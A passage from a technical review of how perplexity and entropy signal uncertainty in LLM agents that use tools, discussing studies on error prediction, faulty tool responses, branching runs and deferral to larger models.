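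The differences in surprisal between successful and failing steps can cancel in a pooled average if they have opposite signs for reasoning and tool-call tokens. Suppose a successful step averages 0.6 nats for reasoning and 0.3 for the tool call, while a failing step averages 0.7 for reasoning and 0.2 for the tool call. If the two parts are equally long, both steps have a pooled average of 0.45 nats and a perplexity of 1.57, so they can't be distinguished by their pooled scores. If the lengths differ, the cancellation is only partial. With three times as many reasoning tokens as tool-call tokens, the pooled perplexity is 1.69 for the successful step and 1.78 for the failing one.

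Failing calls may be easier to predict partly because agents repeat them, though Grotov and Malykh don't establish the cause. They note that agents often loop on the same problem after an error, and a command already in the context is easy to predict the second time, whether or not it works.

The direction may not hold elsewhere. In Ye and colleagues' function calls, wrong calls tended to have higher surprisal than correct ones. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found that the direction can change between harnesses, even with the same model and benchmark. With Gemma-4-31B on MMMU-Pro, wrong runs formed a long tail of low entropy in the OpenCode harness, but had higher entropy than correct runs in ZeroClaw, where the model used few tools. These figures pool entropy over whole trajectories, so they don't contradict the opposite signs within a step, but they suggest that developers should check the direction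 on their own agent before treating high or low entropy as a warning.

Speculative Uncertainty learns the direction from data. For the three most recent steps, it computes three quantities at every token: the small model's surprisal, its entropy, and the gap in log-probability between its most likely token and the one the agent wrote. It summarizes each quantity with eight statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and the trend, separately for reasoning and tool calls. These statistics and the lengths of the two parts make 50 numbers, which a logistic regression turns into a score for the next call. Grotov and Malykh trained it on 10,000 trajectories with 327,098 calls, of which 84.7% ran without an error.

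They tested the scores on held-out trajectories from SWE-rebench (the source of the training data), SWE-Bench Verified (another set of software issues) and DA-Code (a set of data-science tasks). The table gives the AUROC for predicting errors. The comparison method that uses the most information is Holistic Trajectory Calibration, from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. It fits a logistic regression to 48 statistics of the agent's own log-probabilities, with reasoning and tool calls pooled.

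| Score | Model that supplies the probabilities | Tokens | SWE-rebench | SWE-Bench Verified | DA-Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None | None | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Average log-probability | Agent | Whole trajectory | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Average log-probability | Agent | Final block | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Agent | Pooled | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
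| Speculative Uncertainty, untrained | Small model | Separate | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Speculative Uncertainty, trained | Small model | Pooled | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Speculative Uncertainty, trained | Small model | Separate | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Separating the tokens raised the AUROC by 0.05 on all three sets. Training the small model on the agent's trajectories had about three times the effect. Adding the agent's full probability distributions to the text used in that training made little difference, raising the AUROC on SWE-Bench Verified from 0.76 to 0.77.

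The opposite signs may not explain all of the 0.05 gain, because computing every statistic twice also gives the regression about twice as many inputs, including the separate lengths of the reasoning and the tool call. All the results come from single runs without confidence intervals, and Grotov and Malykh warn against reading much into differences of a few points.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which has the best score in the table, pools the two kinds of token. Grotov and Malykh say it averages over the whole trajectory, and argue that this loses the signal in the tool call. But the method also uses variances, extremes and positions within the run, which may preserve some of that signal, and it has the agent's real probabilities. Evidently these advantages outweighed the benefit of splitting the tokens. The study doesn't test splitting them in the agent's own log-probabilities, which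 would be the obvious next experiment. It therefore supports splitting when a small model supplies the probabilities, but leaves open how much splitting would add to the step perplexity in *ParallelMuse*.

Speculative Uncertainty works on models that don't release log-probabilities. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, the AUROC was 0.60 with an untrained small model, 0.69 with one trained on Qwen's trajectories and 0.76 with one trained on Claude's. Scoring a step takes about a tenth of a second. But the small model has to read the reasoning to score it, so it can't score reasoning that a provider hides or only summarizes.

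### Stopping a tool call before it runs

Grotov and Malykh also used the score to intervene. When the predicted chance of success was below a threshold, the harness blocked the call, added a hint that the call would probably fail, and asked the agent to plan again.

| Result | SWE-Bench Verified, without check | With check | DA-Code, without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that produced an error | 21% | 15% | 14% | 6% |
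| Tasks solved | 49% | 44% | 64% | 63% |

The check also reduced tokens per task by 14% on SWE-Bench Verified and 19% on DA-Code. The agent made fewer errors and cost less to run, but it solved fewer tasks.

Part of the reason is that the check blocked many good calls. On SWE-Bench Verified, it caught 72% of the bad calls and had a false-veto rate of 14%. If that rate is the share of good calls it blocked, then out of every 100 calls it would stop about 15 of the 21 bad ones and 11 of the 79 good ones. On DA-Code, by the same calculation, it would stop 10 bad calls and 14 good ones. Grotov and Malykh also point out that a task can still fail after the agent makes a new plan.

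The definition of failure may be another reason. A call counts as failed if it ends with an error code, but programmers often need to see the error. They usually start fixing a bug by reproducing it, and running a test that fails before the fix confirms that the test detects the bug. Blocking such calls would lower the error rate but make the bug harder to find.

The drop from 49% to 44% is uncertain, because SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks and a difference between two independent runs therefore has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. But there is no sign that the check helped the agent solve more tasks. Predicting that a command will produce an error is a much narrower task than predicting that the agent is on the wrong track.

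### Searches and page visits

Tool calls also differ from one another. In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared searching and visiting pages, the two main actions of web-research agents. They measured the average log-probability of each call's tokens (log-perplexity with the sign reversed) in two families of open-weight models, MiroThinker and Qwen3.

When the models skipped their reasoning, search calls were less predictable than page visits. Reasoning before the call made both more predictable, but the effect was considerably larger for searches, so the gap narrowed. The models also wrote 1.65 to 2.95 times as many reasoning tokens before a search as before a page visit.

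Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of options. Someone looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador could word the query in hundreds of sensible ways, while a visit usually means picking a page from a short list. Reasoning narrows down the query but adds little when the options are already listed.

Dilution probably also accounts for some of the gap. Suppose an agent gives each of ten search results a 0.1 probability of being opened. Once it has written enough of an address to identify the page, it only has to copy the rest. If the address is 20 tokens long and all the uncertainty falls on one of them, the perplexity is the twentieth root of 10, or about 1.12, which is close to the minimum of 1 even though the agent chose the page at random.

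*DualSpec* also offers a mathematical argument for the effect of reasoning. If s is the text so far, z the reasoning and a the action, then on average:

H(a | s, z) ≤ H(a | s)

This inequality is a standard result, and it means that, on average, knowing the reasoning can't make the action harder to predict. But the right-hand side is the entropy of the actions the agent would take after reasoning, for an observer who hasn't seen that reasoning. A model that skips reasoning can behave differently. For example, it might write one query with a probability of 0.99 (an entropy of 0.06 nats), whereas reasoning would always lead it to notice an ambiguity and choose evenly between two queries (0.69 nats). The inequality would still hold even though reasoning had made the model less certain, so the evidence that reasoning reduces uncertainty has to come from the measurement.

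Lower uncertainty is of little use unless the queries improve, so Zhong and colleagues also measured accuracy. On 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, they removed the large model's reasoning before one type of action at a time.

| Reasoning removed before | MiroThinker | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.11% | 29.13% |
| Searches | 57.28% | 23.30% |
| Page visits | 64.08% | 28.16% |

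When the models skipped reasoning before searches, each answered six fewer questions correctly. When they skipped it before page visits, MiroThinker answered one more correctly and Qwen3 one fewer. Six questions out of 103 is a small difference, but it was the same for both models and fits the pattern in the probabilities. *DualSpec* uses this pattern to save time. A small model reasons about searches, and the large model usually chooses pages without reasoning.

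This is a problem for any method that ranks steps by tool-call perplexity. *ParallelMuse* ranks searches and visits together, so searches would tend to rank highest even if the agent was just as unsure which page to open as what to search for. Ranking each tool's calls separately would avoid this, provided the agent had made enough calls to each tool to compare.

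## Tokens the agent reads in tool responses

The two sets of tokens in *ParallelMuse* contain only what the model wrote, so they exclude the text of search results and web pages. If that text were included, perplexity would mostly measure how predictable the retrieved text is.

Suppose a step has 200 reasoning tokens with a perplexity of 1.3, a 10-token tool call with a perplexity of 2.24, and a 3,000-token retrieved page with an average surprisal of 2 nats. The perplexity of all 3,210 tokens together is 6.61. Doubling the perplexity of both the reasoning and the tool call would raise it only to 6.91. If the page were predictable boilerplate instead, at 0.5 nats per token, the combined perplexity would be 1.63, even though the agent wrote the same tokens.

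A model computes a probability distribution at every position of the text it reads, so anyone running an open-weight model can score a tool response separately and look for signs of a fault. The tool response also changes the probabilities of everything the agent writes next.

### Using surprisal to find faulty responses

*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether surprisal can show that a tool has returned something wrong. The tests used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and has 16 tools, including one for looking up orders.

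They had an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, score each response of n tokens twice. One score uses only the tool's schema, which specifies the form of its output. The other adds the whole history, including the shop's policy, the customer's messages and all earlier tool responses:

S₀ = −(1/n) log P(response | schema)

S₁ = −(1/n) log P(response | schema and history)

G = S₁ − S₀

The history normally makes a response easier to predict, so G should be negative, and it was for all 53 unaltered responses. A false payment ID should move G closer to zero if the correct one appeared earlier in the conversation, because the history then makes the correct ID easy to predict while a false one remains improbable. S₀ should stay about the same, because the schema indicates that an order record contains a payment ID but not which one, so any particular ID is improbable under the schema alone.

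Xu and colleagues altered one order lookup per task and left everything before it unchanged. They tried three faults:

- A failed call, in which an error message replaces the order record.
- A false payment ID, which has the right format but doesn't belong to the customer.
- A false order status, which is one of the seven legal values but changes what the shop's policy lets the agent do.

They also computed the model's probability for each of 17 possible next actions (calling one of the 16 tools or replying to the customer). The table compares each faulty response with its correct version.

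| Fault | Cases | S₀ rose | G rose | Most likely next action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call | 53 | 53 | 45 | 15 of 22 |
| False payment ID | 37 | 18 | 30 | 0 of 16 |
| False order status | 46 | 25 | 26 | 6 of 20 |

The last column leaves out cases in which the model was already almost certain of its next action after the correct response.

Surprisal clearly detected the failed calls, which are improbable under the schema alone. It also detected most of the false payment IDs, but only through G. G rose in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct ID appeared word for word in the history, and in none of the other six, where the agent hadn't yet looked up the customer's details. For the false order status, both scores rose about as often as they would by chance. Recognizing that fault often requires working out what the policy implies, not just noticing that two strings differ.

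The next-action probabilities changed mainly after a different pair of faults, the failed call and the false order status. After a failed call, the probability of using a tool that rereads the records rose in 34 of 53 cases and fell in two. The false payment ID had little effect on the next action. The false order status changed the next action less often than a failed call did, but the changes were more worrying. Counting later steps as well, it changed the most likely action 15 times, never to a tool that would check the records and nine times to one that would alter them.

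Entropy alone would have been misleading here. In 15 of the 22 failed calls where the model was initially somewhat uncertain, the entropy of its next action dropped to almost zero. Often the model had become nearly certain that it should repeat the lookup, which is a sensible reaction to an error but doesn't show that the response was useful.

A failed call also raised the surprisal of the next tool response given the history, although that response was identical with and without the fault. The increase occurred in all 51 tasks where another response followed the failed call, with a median of 0.085 nats per token. Two calls later, the median difference was 0.008. High surprisal can therefore result from a missing earlier response even when the current one is correct.

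These results come from one small model, one set of tasks and one type of lookup. Xu and colleagues also replayed a fixed sequence of actions, so they measured the immediate reaction to a fault, not whether the agent finished its task. Every comparison also uses the correct version of the same response, which an agent in real use doesn't have. Its operator would instead need a threshold for G that works across different responses, which is harder.

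### The entropy of a whole trajectory

Tool responses also have a place in the uncertainty of a whole trajectory. Oh and colleagues use the chain rule for entropy, which splits the entropy of a sequence into the entropy of each part given everything before it:

H(trajectory) = H(start) + Σ [ H(aₜ | everything before aₜ) + H(oₜ | everything before oₜ) ]

Here aₜ is what the agent writes in step t, oₜ is the observation (the tool's response), and H(start) is the entropy of the task and the wording of the request. If a model never calls a tool, there are no observation terms, so once the start is fixed, the total is the sum of the entropies of its reasoning steps. For an agent that calls tools, that sum omits the observation terms.

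Suppose an agent always sends the same query, and the search tool returns one of four pages with equal probability. Each page names a different headmaster, and the agent always answers with the name on the page. The query has zero entropy, and so does the answer given the page. The action terms therefore add up to zero even though four different answers are equally likely, because the 2 bits of uncertainty are in the tool's response.

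The sum of the action terms also differs from the entropy of the actions alone. In this example, the query and answer together have 2 bits of entropy for someone who never sees the page. Each action term in the chain rule is conditioned on the earlier responses, so it excludes uncertainty about what those responses would be.

Estimating the observation terms is difficult because the agent's model doesn't generate the tool responses. The average surprisal the model assigns to these responses is never less than their true entropy and can be much greater. If the model assigns low probability to a database's record format, every record will have high surprisal, even if the database returns the same record every time.

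Oh and colleagues examined this gap on τ²-bench, where a separate language model plays the customer. They scored the customer's messages with both the agent's model and the model that wrote them, and the average surprisals differed markedly. They suggest using another model to predict what the environment will return. Lin and colleagues argue that introspection on the agent's model cannot estimate the uncertainty from noisy tools and changing environments.

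The observation term also depends on whose knowledge it is based on. A lookup in a fixed database has zero entropy for someone who knows the database's contents, but an agent that has seen only the conversation may have no idea what the record will contain.

Even a complete entropy total wouldn't give the agent's chance of success. An agent that always opens the same wrong page and copies its answer has zero entropy and always fails. Another agent might choose with equal probability among ten wordings of a query that all find the right page, and its entropy would be 2.3 nats.

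### Whether entropy rises or falls after a response

*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025), an early report on how tool responses affect what an agent writes next, studied one agent that used a search engine and another that ran Python code. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens the agent generated after each tool response, often above its level at the start of the task. The rise was larger after searches than after Python runs.

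Dong and colleagues attribute the rise to the difference between outside text and the model's own reasoning. A search returns paragraphs in many styles, while Python often returns just a number. Their training method, ARPO, uses the rise to decide where to start extra runs.

*AlphaDiana* (October 2026) described a system for comparing agents in different harnesses and tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam. Entropy often fell after tool responses, whether the run's final answer was right or wrong. A fall in entropy therefore didn't show that the response had helped.

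*Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* compares the entropy of the whole reasoning passage before a tool call with that of the whole passage after it, and links the direction of the change to the quality of the call. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each call had provided relevant and useful information. The table gives the average change in entropy, multiplied by 1,000.

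| Model | Quality of call | Mathematics | Multi-step questions | Deep web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Poor | +17.8 | +37.9 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Good | −37.3 | −14.5 | −23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Poor | −1.0 | +33.0 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Good | −41.0 | +1.4 | −30.3 |

Entropy usually fell after good calls and rose after poor ones, with small exceptions for Llama. The direction looks less reliable in a second analysis, of 15,124 calls by Qwen3-8B on three web-search benchmarks. Entropy fell after good calls on all three, but after poor calls it rose on one and fell on the other two. On those two, it fell further after good calls, so the size of the fall still gave some information about the quality of the call.

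The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a weakness in this evidence because its input included the reasoning that followed each response, and the researchers measured the entropy of that same text. If confident reasoning made a call look more useful, the judge's scores would correlate with entropy even if the response itself had no effect on it.

Training can also change how far entropy falls. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B more if a larger share of its calls lowered entropy, entropy fell by an average of 40.5 after poor calls, on the scale above. Before that training, it fell by an average of 25.1 after good calls. A threshold that separated good calls from poor ones in the original model would fail to do so in the trained one.

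### Why the results differ

The disagreement is probably due in part to comparing different stretches of text. *AlphaDiana* plots entropy by position after the response, so its curves can fall from a high starting point. Dong and colleagues looked for a jump at that starting point, so both findings can be true of the same run.

Suppose the reasoning before a tool call has an average entropy of 0.4 nats. After the response, the agent writes 500 tokens, and the average is 0.8 for the first 50 and 0.3 for the other 450. Three reasonable comparisons give three different results:

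| Comparison | Change in entropy |
|---|---|
| First 50 tokens after the response, against the reasoning before the call | +0.40 |
| The next 450 tokens, against the first 50 | −0.50 |
| The whole passage after the response, against the reasoning before the call | −0.05 |

Dong and colleagues, *AlphaDiana* and *Rethinking the Role of Entropy* make roughly these comparisons, in that order. All three findings would result if the agent were briefly uncertain while interpreting a page and then wrote a long, predictable passage.

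Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, provide better evidence about the effect of position. They trained agents on AppWorld, where the agent completes tasks across simulated applications and automatic checks test the result. They reran the checks after every step to identify which steps had made progress, so they didn't need another model to judge progress. They then measured the entropy of the next 120 tokens after tool errors, after progress and after steps with neither.

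In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model before training, entropy over the first 20 tokens after an error was 0.235 nats higher than after an ordinary step in the same run. The difference was 0.245 nats after training with ProCredit, which rewards each step's progress, and 0.129 nats after GRPO, a common method that here rewarded only the final result. After progress, entropy over tokens 21 to 60 was lower than after an ordinary step, by 0.093 nats in the ProCredit model and 0.025 nats in the GRPO model.

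The rise in entropy after an error can also fade quickly. In the 9-billion-parameter model trained with ProCredit, it had disappeared by tokens 61 to 120, where the difference from ordinary steps was −0.008 nats. With GRPO, the difference was still 0.065 nats. A researcher who measured only those tokens would conclude that errors raise entropy with GRPO but not with ProCredit.

Entropy therefore depends on the model and its training as well as the measurement window. Training lowered the entropy of ordinary steps too. In the 4-billion-parameter model, entropy over tokens 21 to 60 fell from 0.57 nats to 0.37 with ProCredit and 0.24 with GRPO. An entropy of 0.4 nats would have been low for the original model but high for either trained one.

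It is less clear how much the task matters. Dong and colleagues' comparison of search and Python suggests that the type of response matters, but their two agents also worked on different problems. In *AlphaDiana*, the relation between entropy and the number of tool calls also varied with the harness. With Gemma in OpenClaw, entropy was highest in runs with a single call, while in OpenCode the same model's entropy peaked at about four calls among runs with wrong answers. These curves compare different runs, so they don't show how entropy changed within a run.

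*AlphaDiana* also calculates entropy from only the most likely tokens, which can hide a rise spread over many unlikely ones. None of these studies applies all three comparisons to the same trajectories. Doing so would take little extra work and would help separate the effect of the window from the effects of the model and the task.

### A fluent but false page

A page can lower an agent's perplexity even if it is false. Suppose an agent gives two single-token names for the headmaster a probability of 50% each, then opens a page from a source that gets such names right 70% of the time. A careful reader would now give the name on the page a probability of 70%, for a perplexity of 1.43. A model that mostly copies what it reads might give it 99%, which would lower the name's perplexity from 2 to 1.01 even if the page was wrong.

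Most available tests of this problem use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages and a model answers a question from them. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes a case with ten candidate passages, including one that supported the correct answer and one that was misleading. The model's answer had an entropy of 0.0021 with the supporting passage and 0.0013 with the misleading one, the lowest of all ten. Keeping the lowest-entropy answer therefore meant keeping a wrong one. This is a single example and the difference is tiny, but both values are so close to zero that entropy gave no useful warning.

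*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading context often made models give consistently wrong answers, while results without context were more mixed. Asking the same question several times may not expose the error, because the answers could all repeat the same false claim.

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) reports that existing uncertainty measures gave systematically low values once a model had context, whether or not the context was relevant to the question. True and relevant documents can also lower measured uncertainty. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) found that, on questions models answered correctly both with and without documents, relevant documents significantly raised the average log-probability of the answer in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Perplexity can therefore drop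 after an agent reads a helpful page, an irrelevant page or a false one.

In some settings, answers that the retrieved text doesn't support tend to have lower perplexity than answers it does support. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) gave models only the top retrieved passage and tested whether perplexity was higher for unsupported answers. The AUROC was 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Both scores are below 0.5, the level expected by chance.

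This is probably because a model can assign high probability to an answer from memory even when the passage doesn't contain it. Such an answer may still be true, so this case differs somewhat from that of the false page. Retrieving a second passage restored a high AUROC where the ranking had reversed, but more passages can also add distractions. A second passage would help little if it repeated the first one's mistake.

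Comparing the page with the agent's history, as Xu and colleagues do with tool responses, works only if something in the history conflicts with the page. They expect that a plausible false note that contradicts nothing won't be detectable from either surprisal or the next-action probabilities, but they didn't test this. The order of reading would matter too. If an agent reads a false page first and bases its reasoning on the wrong headmaster, the correct name on a later page will have high surprisal.

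## When uncertainty peaks, and its use to branch or defer

An agent's perplexity varies during a run, and some systems use this variation to decide where to use extra computation. *ParallelMuse* starts new runs from an agent's most uncertain steps. Other systems continue the same run but pass uncertain steps to a larger model.

### Where the most uncertain steps fall

In *ParallelMuse*, Li and colleagues ran several agents on a subset of BrowseComp and looked for the four steps with the highest perplexity, measuring tool calls and reasoning separately. Tool-call perplexity tended to peak at the start, before the agent had retrieved anything. Reasoning perplexity peaked slightly later, when the agent began working through its first results. They report that both then declined as the agent gathered information.

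Their figure plots a smoothed distribution of the positions of these steps. It shows where the highest perplexities occurred but not how high they were, so a run whose perplexity fell from 3 to 1.2 could look the same as one where it fell from 1.3 to 1.2. The figure also leaves out later steps, on the grounds that agents are typically more certain by then, and it doesn't separate successful runs from failed ones.

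An early peak can also arise just because runs differ in length, since only the longer runs have late steps. Suppose half the runs have 8 steps and half have 40, and the four most uncertain steps in each run fall at random. The first eight positions would contain 60% of all the most uncertain steps, and each of those positions would contain six times as many as any later one.

Run length affects both kinds of token equally, so it can't explain why reasoning peaked later than tool calls. The choice of tools might explain some of the early peak in tool-call perplexity. An agent has to search before it has results to open, and *DualSpec* found that search calls are less predictable than page visits. Later queries may also be more predictable because they can reuse names the agent has just read.

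### Reasoning without tools

Perplexity can rise as a model reasons without tools. In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B answer 50 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets and measured the perplexity of each thought, roughly a sentence. They found that perplexity rose as the reasoning progressed on all four. They explain that models often open with stock phrases like "Let us think step by step", whereas later sentences contain calculations and names specific to the question. Specific text is harder to predict even if the model is becoming surer of its answer.

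To measure uncertainty about the answer, Zhou and colleagues computed the perplexity of every answer option after each thought, scaled these perplexities to add up to one, and took their entropy. In the later stages of unusually long runs on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the text became less predictable while this entropy fell, meaning that the choice between yes and no became clearer.

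With more than two options, the second measure is harder to interpret because it uses perplexities instead of probabilities. If a model has settled on one of four options and finds the other three equally implausible, the entropy is 1.10 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. The entropy can be much lower if the model has ruled out one option and can't decide among the rest.

Farzaneh and Simeone measured the perplexity of the answer a model would give if it stopped reasoning at a given point. On grade-school arithmetic problems that the model eventually got wrong, this perplexity fell as the reasoning continued. The perplexity of the reasoning and that of the resulting answer can therefore move in opposite directions.

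This makes the slightly later peak in *ParallelMuse* ambiguous. An agent's first reasoning passage may largely restate the question and outline a plan, which is easy to predict. Its reasoning perplexity could then rise at the next step because the text becomes more specific, even if the agent is no less sure.

### How branching works

The branching method in *ParallelMuse* has four stages:

1. The agent completes one or more runs from scratch. The default is one.
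2. The software computes the perplexity of every step, using either reasoning tokens or tool-call tokens, and selects the steps with the highest values. The default is two steps.
3. From each selected step, the software starts new runs, three by default. Each keeps all the text before that step and generates a new continuation.
4. The new runs proceed in parallel until each has its own final answer.

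If the second step of the headmaster search had the highest perplexity, for example, three new runs would each keep the first query and its results, then continue independently. The defaults add up to seven runs (1 + 2 × 3), although the stated budget is eight. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Li and colleagues use perplexity to choose these steps because they expect high uncertainty to mean more varied continuations. If an agent gives a tool call a probability of 95%, three new attempts will all repeat it 86% of the time. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training agents, likewise avoids low-entropy steps because they produce near-duplicates. It describes entropy as "well-calibrated by construction", but that is true only of how varied the model's next token will be, not of whether the alternatives lead to different results.

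The position with the highest entropy may also be a poor place to branch. *TreeAdv* (2026) found that some high-entropy positions were whitespace, brackets or mathematical formatting, so it keeps a list of tokens at which it never branches. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) instead calculates entropy over the choice of tool.

Branching saves tokens because the new runs don't regenerate the shared text. A branch that reuses p tokens and generates s new ones saves a fraction p/(p + s) of the tokens a full run would generate. If uncertainty peaks early, this fraction is small. In a 30-step run with steps of equal length, a branch from step 4 reuses three steps and saves 10%. Li and colleagues report savings of up to 28%.

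They also estimate the total speedup as roughly (1 + Σp/Σs) × P, where P is the number of branches running at once. But runs from scratch can also execute in parallel, so P isn't an advantage of branching. Branching can take longer, because the software can't rank the steps until the first run has finished. With enough hardware, eight 30-step runs from scratch would finish in the time of 30 steps, while a first run followed by branches from step 4 would take the time of 57 steps.

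### Results of branching

Li and colleagues compared branching with runs from scratch on 200 BrowseComp questions, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, 103 from GAIA and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the average percentage of runs that ended in a correct answer, before answers were combined. "Both" means one branching step came from each ranking.

| Model | Perplexity used for branching | BrowseComp | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
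|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | None (from scratch) | 34.9 | 36.0 | 74.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reasoning | 37.9 | 43.1 | 76.1 | 36.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Tool calls | 39.9 | 41.6 | 77.9 | 37.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Both | 38.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | None (from scratch) | 23.2 | 36.1 | 61.0 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Reasoning | 26.5 | 39.8 | 60.2 | 26.4 |
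| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Tool calls | 23.8 | 37.9 | 60.6 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Both | 23.4 | 38.1 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

Tool-call perplexity worked best for GPT-OSS on three of the four benchmarks, and reasoning perplexity worked best for DeepSeek on three. On GAIA, every kind of branching lowered DeepSeek's score by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS already reasons consistently well, so new attempts at its reasoning add little. They argue that DeepSeek, which calls tools outside its thinking mode, has weaker reasoning and so more room for improvement. This is plausible, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the results. They also used these results to choose which kind of perplexity to use in their main experiments on the same benchmarks. This probably makes the main results look a little better than they would on new questions.

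Making runs more varied doesn't by itself raise the average success rate. Suppose an agent is equally likely to write a good or a bad query at step 5, and then succeeds 60% of the time after the good one and 20% after the bad one. The average success rate is 40% whether runs start from scratch, always branch just before step 5, or always branch just after it. In the last case, half the branches start with the good query and half with the bad one.

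The average improves only if the method tends to go back before bad choices and keep good ones. If it branched before step 5 when the query was bad and after it when the query was good, the new runs would succeed 50% of the time. A reliable gain in the table would therefore suggest that perplexity is often high where a run goes wrong. Variety among the runs would raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but the table doesn't measure that.

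Many of the gains are only a few points, and branches from the same step aren't independent because they share a prefix. If the first run settled on the wrong person before the branching point, all the branches start with that mistake. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 14% on some questions and 86% on the others. With eight independent runs on each of 200 questions, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. If all the branched runs on a question succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be about 2.6 points.

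By that standard, GPT-OSS's gains of 5.6 to 7.1 points on the Chinese benchmark look reliable, since the worst-case standard error is about 2.2 points. Its 5.0-point gain on BrowseComp is less certain, and most of DeepSeek's gains could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues don't report a control that branches at random steps, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing steps by perplexity and how much from other features of the method, such as the way run length affects which steps it selects. Their closest test is a preliminary one that branched without separating reasoning from tool calls. It brought no gain, even though those runs also shared prefixes.

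That result is puzzling because reasoning usually makes up most of a step in a thinking model, so perplexity over all tokens should rank steps much as reasoning perplexity does. Yet reasoning perplexity gave GPT-OSS gains of 3.0 and 7.1 points on the two BrowseComp sets. Tool calls may have made up more of each step than expected, or some of the gains may have been due to chance. Li and colleagues omit the figures for the preliminary test, so it's hard to tell.

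*TreeRL* (2025) does include a random control, though on mathematics problems without tools. It branches at individual high-entropy tokens, often the word "wait". The table shows its results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 500-problem set. A problem appears to count as solved if any attempt is correct, since the pass rate rises sharply with the number of separate attempts.

| Method | Pass rate, smaller budget | Tokens | Pass rate, larger budget | Tokens |
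|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 52.4% | 19,858 | 67.4% | 79,367 |
| Branching at random | 54.8% | 24,213 | 70.0% | 89,452 |
| Branching at high entropy | 56.9% | 22,268 | 71.0% | 77,768 |

More than half of the improvement with both budgets didn't depend on measuring uncertainty. Branching at random produced 2.4 of the 4.5 points gained with the smaller budget and 2.6 of the 3.6 points gained with the larger one. Choosing high-entropy tokens added the remaining 2.1 and 1.0 points, or about ten and five problems. Random branching also used more tokens, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of entropy.

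### Gains from combining answers

*ParallelMuse* reports an improvement of up to 62% using both branching and a separate method for producing one answer from several runs. A model condenses each run into a short report containing the plan, the tools used, the intermediate answers and the final reasoning. It then reads all the reports and gives a single answer, without calling any more tools.

| BrowseComp score | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus |
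|---|---|---|
| Average run from scratch | 34.9 | 23.2 |
| Average run with the better kind of branching | 39.9 | 26.5 |
| Majority vote over eight runs from scratch | 48.5 | 30.0 |
| Branching and combined reports | 56.5 | 39.0 |

For GPT-OSS, branching raised the average run's score by 5.0 points, while the full system scored 21.6 points above a single run from scratch. A plain majority vote gained 13.6 points without any branching. The total gain can't be divided cleanly between branching and the final stage, because branching also gives the final stage better runs to work with. But Li and colleagues also tested the reports on eight runs from scratch, where the reports alone gave the largest improvement of the methods they compared.

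The final stage doesn't use token probabilities. Li and colleagues tried weighting each run's vote by the model's confidence, but on BrowseComp this did worse than an unweighted vote for three of their four models. They attribute this to tool responses, which shift the model's probabilities and make its confidence less reliable. The same objection applies to the perplexities they use for branching, because every step after the first follows at least one tool response.

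### Passing uncertain steps to a larger model

In deferral, which Farzaneh and Simeone use, a small model hands its high-perplexity actions to a larger model, then resumes from the new state. Unlike branching, deferral doesn't require a finished run, so it can stop a bad action before the agent carries it out.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which a small model first reasons and then picks one command from a list. To decide which text to score, the researchers collected 2,411 steps from a small model, Qwen3-80B, and had GPT-5.2 judge whether each was sensible. GPT-5.2 rejected 856, often for repeating an earlier action. The table shows the AUROC for identifying the rejected steps.

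| Score | Action | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Total surprisal | 0.704 | 0.682 |

Scoring the action worked better than scoring the reasoning, especially for the two averages. Total surprisal worked almost as well on the reasoning, probably because it increases with length and the model wrote more before poor actions. Perplexity of the action also did better than every method that compares several sampled actions, the best of which reached 0.671. These results may not apply to web search, because each ALFWorld action is one of a fixed list of commands, while a search query can take many forms.

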